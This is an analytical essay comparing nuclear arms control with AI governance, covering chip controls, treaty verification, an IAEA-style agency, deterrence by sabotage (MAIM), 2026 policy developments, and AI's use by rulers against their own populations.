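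The most likely reason is that a nuclear weapon is useless for governing. A ruler can't use one to break up a demonstration in his own capital or to find out who organized it. He still needs police, informers, tax collectors and soldiers who will obey. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers, in the colony where France was testing its bombs. On April 25 France exploded one in the Sahara, possibly to keep it out of the rebels' hands. The revolt collapsed that night, largely because conscripts who had heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios would not follow the generals.

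The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 warheads in August 1991, when senior officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and took away the briefcase used to authorize a launch. The briefcase did not help them against the crowds that surrounded the Russian parliament in Moscow. Units sent against the parliament hesitated or changed sides, and the coup failed in three days. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

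Nuclear weapons may still help a dictator by keeping foreign armies out. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. North Korea's government has cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons, but it still relies on informers, prison camps and an army of about a million to control the population.

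## How far nuclear governance is a guide to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that are mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear experience. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles and policy reports in English, then followed up their references. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

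The works cover four topics: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between great powers, international agencies and treaties, and safety rules inside one country. Work on the early years mostly studies the period from the discovery of fission to the failure of the Baruch Plan. Work on safety rules draws on nuclear power stations rather than bombs, and includes proposals to require developers to show in advance that risks are below a fixed limit, report near misses and accept liability for disasters.

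Hatz answers the common objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare by arguing that much of what scholars learn from the comparison doesn't require the two to be alike. Theories of deterrence give people a precise way to describe how competition over AI differs from nuclear competition. People can also learn from failures, as Toby Ord did when he studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be too close behind to leave them much time. Governments seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international body in 1946, so people who propose something equally drastic for AI can point to a precedent.

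A review of arguments can't prove that any of them is right. The 43 works draw on a single history, so they are not 43 independent tests, and nobody can rerun the 1940s under a different policy. Hatz's selection rules also favored writers who found the comparison useful, since someone who thought it worthless would be unlikely to base recommendations on it. If a policy that would fail for AI also counts as a lesson, hardly any result could show that the comparison is useless. Each proposal to copy a nuclear policy therefore needs its own test.

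### The two technologies compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Does nuclear experience carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Plutonium or enriched uranium, needed for every bomb | Advanced chips, needed in large numbers to train a model but not to copy it | Partly |
| Detectability | Radioactive material and large plants | Large data centers are visible, but their calculations are not | Partly |
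| Civilian use | Mainly electricity and medicine | Almost every kind of work | Little |
| Private ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own most of the leading models | Mainly from the regulation of power stations |
| Speed of spread | Nine countries have them after 81 years | Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it within hours | Little |
| Visible disaster | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing comparable that people agree AI caused | Little |
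| Use against one's own population | Almost none | Surveillance, policing and propaganda | Hardly at all |

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training the largest models meets the last two conditions for now, but running a stolen copy of a smaller model may meet neither.

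In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), Horowitz and Kahn emphasize a difference that the table leaves out. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even a crude, outdated bomb transforms its position in the world. But the value of AI increases by degrees, so a treaty can't simply separate countries that have it from those that don't.

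RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never so clear. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where peaceful use ended, and governments had to negotiate the answer. For example, most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, some research reactors use 20%, and bombs usually need about 90%, with no natural break in between. This is a good reply to the claim that AI is unique in lacking clear limits. But better software can make a limit on AI obsolete within a few years, whereas a negotiated limit on enrichment stays meaningful for decades.

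The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima may not be a major obstacle to agreement. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, yet the 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy failed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Rivals may be more likely to reach an agreement after a near miss that endangers them both than after a disaster that only one of them suffers.

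### Telling military use from civilian use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a theory about which features of a technology make arms control possible. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country in a war. In the earlier Baruch Plan example, the United States needed visits to 70% of suspicious sites and the Soviet Union would accept only 40%. If military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart, the share of sites that inspectors need to visit falls below 70%. If the technology has few uses, inspectors learn little about anything else, so the share that the inspected country will accept rises above 40%.

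Vaynman and Volpe applied this theory to 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses in the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties faced few technical obstacles | Warships: treaties relied mainly on each side's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear material: treaties needed intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, after 1970, satellites: almost no new treaties |

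Changes in technology can make arms control easier or harder. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the United States demanded inspections. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and agreements followed. Changes in satellite technology made arms control harder. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

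Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be one of the hardest technologies to control. The same model might help a bank and an air force, so treaty inspectors would need access to its inner workings to find out what it was for. They might then learn commercial and military secrets unrelated to the treaty.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains well why countries accept nuclear inspectors, because inspectors learn little about an army by measuring plutonium. Whether it applies to AI is less certain. They studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that support weapons or form part of them, such as microprocessors. Much military AI is of this kind. They also had only five cases in the hardest category, and one of these, biotechnology, has a treaty without effective verification.

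Governments could avoid judging the purpose of an AI system by limiting every training run above a certain size. The American consultants of 1946 had the same idea when they proposed banning all national uranium mines. With AI, this approach would sacrifice more benefits, because the limit would also stop large models meant for medicine or industry. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behavior instead. For example, states might promise never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon, although other states could discover a violation only after it had happened.

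### Chips treated like uranium

Chips are the most promising chokepoint because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can therefore control chips in ways they cannot control data or algorithms. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal is modeled on Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their leading developers, share the benefits of AI, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay outside.

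Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. A trained model also has no nuclear equivalent, because a thief who copies one can use it without repeating the training, while someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium.

Chips would also be hard to track closely enough. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips 100 days, and that inspectors monitor 5 million chips but lose track of 1%. The missing 50,000 chips could train the model in 200 days. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, the same chips could do it in 50 days two years later. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of missing chips they tolerate, whereas the IAEA has used the same threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades.

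Supporters can reply that controls are useful even if they only delay a rival or make cheating expensive. Drawing on his study of nuclear treaty verification, Mauricio Baker argues that the problems of verifying AI treaties could become as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments focus on chips and develop inspection methods before they need them. His argument is convincing for the largest training runs, at least while they need so much hardware.

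Uranium ore turned out to be common, but nuclear weapons could still be controlled because enriching uranium was difficult. Advanced chips offer a similar opportunity for control of AI, because making them depends on machines that very few companies can build. But a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and China has since invested heavily in its own chip industry. The restrictions may therefore hasten the day when China no longer needs to import advanced chips.

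### An international agency with inspectors

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. Supporters of such a body want it to set safety standards, do research and check that countries keep their promises. Most of the studies Hatz reviewed that discuss the idea warn against copying the IAEA directly.

One problem is that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, while there is no comparable test for whether an AI system will do something harmful. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that experts on both sides can repeat a measurement like this and agree on the result. Researchers who study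 the inner workings of AI models can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

Inspectors could check simpler facts, such as whether a developer trained a model in the way it reported. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it. If 5% of the record is false, checking 60 parts gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one false part (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But they would need the developer's code and data, a kind of disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse. The check would also miss a secret data center, much as inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program before 1991.

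The IAEA can report a violation but can't force a government to stop. Defenders of the IAEA as a model for AI answer that it was weak at first and gained powers gradually. RWTH Aachen notes that governments adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. An AI agency could likewise start by collecting accident reports and agreeing on standard tests. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control and recommend that countries first share information about their military AI.

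Starting small is sensible for an AI agency, but it would have much less time to develop than nuclear inspectors had. The IAEA opened in 1957, and until after 1997 most countries had no agreement that let inspectors visit undeclared sites. An AI agency that developed at that pace would always be regulating the previous generation of systems.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If governments can't agree on limits, they might still deter one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country considering using superintelligent AI to dominate the world would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have little reason to try. The rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks,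 and physically attack data centers if nothing else worked.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. Each country would have to know that the others were ready to act, or it might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want to stop terrorists and reckless governments from getting large numbers of chips, and suggest verification and jointly controlled off-switches. They point out that nuclear deterrence also had to be deliberately maintained, for example through the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses.

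The threat of sabotage has to be believable to deter a government from pursuing an AI project. Suppose the government values success at 100, staying out of the race at 30 and a failed attempt at −20. If sabotage stops the project with probability p, the expected value of trying is 100 − 120p, which is less than 30 only if p is above about 58%. If the rival has only a 70% chance of attacking, its attacks would have to work more than about 83% of the time to deter the project. A government that privately thought its data centers were well protected might still go ahead.

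*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the difficulty that AI projects would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so much that rival governments couldn't watch and sabotage them. Countries would also need clear limits they could monitor, but it is hard to say exactly when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence fails if an important decision-maker doesn't believe in it, and that it may be temporary because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier. It also warns that sabotage could lead to nuclear war, though it concedes that an unrestricted race also risks escalation.

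Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a country to strike a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone. This is closer to the preventive attacks that some Americans urged in the 1940s. Attacks on Iran's nuclear program suggest that sabotage may delay a project while making it harder to monitor. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors knew less about its uranium than before. China could also retaliate against sabotage in ways that Iran could not.

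### Limits that don't fix one side's lead

Chip controls, inspections and deterrence all depend on what rivals will accept. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, argue that a country will reject limits that seem to make its rival's lead permanent. In Hatz's summary, they contrast the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar shared understanding of what would make AI competition stable.

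The RAND argument fits the superpowers' behavior, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the lead of the five countries that already had the bomb, and most other countries joined anyway. The argument is therefore more convincing for rivals that could catch up than for countries that probably could not. Even rivals may accept an unequal limit for a time if they gain something else from it. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller quota of battleships than Britain and the United States, but it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

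If the argument holds for AI, China would probably reject an American proposal to freeze development while the United States was ahead, however good the inspections were. Waiting until the two countries were equal could make a treaty easier to accept, but it could also make both sides more reckless until they signed it. Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, found in a model of technology races that closely matched competitors can be especially dangerous because each is tempted to cut corners on safety. Equality would also be hard to recognize, because countries can count each other's missile launchers but may not know how capable each other's unreleased models are.

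### What happened in 2026

The year's events give some evidence about what companies and governments will accept. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, asked the companies to pause this research, but the joint statement announced no pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

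This resembles the physicists' attempts at secrecy before the first atomic bomb. Two companies made similar discoveries independently, so a laboratory in another country could do the same. The public warning may also help such a laboratory, because its researchers now know there is something to find, as Flyorov did when Western journals stopped publishing on fission. But people can protect themselves by switching to newer encryption that doesn't have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. There was no similar remedy for the bomb in 1940, so the physicists had to rely more on secrecy.

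VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name his sources. If he is right, the government already has a kind of control over private AI that many writers expected would require new laws. The public can't tell whether the government uses this power to prevent disasters, gain an intelligence advantage or favor certain companies. Secrecy about nuclear weapons created the same problem for Congress.

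The public arrangements for governing AI are mostly voluntary. In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to aim for a board review of their compliance by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has more influence over the audit than a country has over an IAEA inspection.

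Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations, although it can also ask them to delay publication. These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a leading AI company without ruining its business, which is some evidence against the gloomiest predictions about inspection, but a company might still refuse inspectors from a rival country. The right to redact also suggests that disclosure is a concern even among Americans.

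Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power stations. None is law yet, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. The proposals fit Hatz's observation that domestic safety is one of the more hopeful uses of nuclear experience, because a government can require inspections at home without a rival's consent.

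Britain has proposed the most ambitious international step, a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it agreed by the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Its aims include human control of AI, openness about risks, and independent checks on developers, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham hopes the members will sign it at a summit in November 2027, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing that AI needs only a strong and smart president.

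The Compact avoids the problem that RAND identified, since its announced aims don't freeze anyone's position. But they include no limit on chips or models and no penalty for breaking the agreement, so countries would give up little by signing. The Compact is closer to the early, modest stage of nuclear cooperation than to the treaties that restricted arsenals. If the United States and China both signed, that would show that they share some concern about losing control of AI, but not that either would slow down.

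### Rulers and the people they rule

Burnham's first guardrail is that "AI does what we want", but it doesn't specify who "we" are. If a dictator had sole control of AI, it would still be under complete human control. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose people can't vote their rulers out.

Nuclear treaties regulate power between states, so they leave open the question of who holds power within them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies the same rules to democracies and dictatorships that lack nuclear weapons, and its inspectors account for a country's uranium without examining who governs it. This omission did limited harm because rulers had little use for the bomb against their own people, but they can use AI for that purpose. The police systems that reduced protest in China between 2014 and 2020 used far less computing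 power than today's largest models, so a limit on the largest training runs would not have affected them. An AI-enabled coup could also take place without breaking a treaty that only regulates power between states.

Some nuclear-style controls on AI could strengthen a ruler. A government that licensed every large data center could keep dangerous models from terrorists, but it could also deny computing power to the opposition. If a treaty allowed only a few official projects, whoever controlled them would face less competition at home. But if Deudney's argument about nuclear weapons also applies to AI, a treaty could protect freedom indirectly by making governments less afraid of sudden attack.

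Other kinds of law do address what governments may do to their own people. The European Union's AI Act, for example, restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. But it binds countries that already have elections and independent courts. A worldwide version would lack the mutual fear that sustains arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles because each feared the other's, whereas a government has little to fear from a rival's surveillance of the rival's own citizens, and may want similar tools itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the use of tear gas as a weapon of war but still allows police to use it against crowds at home.
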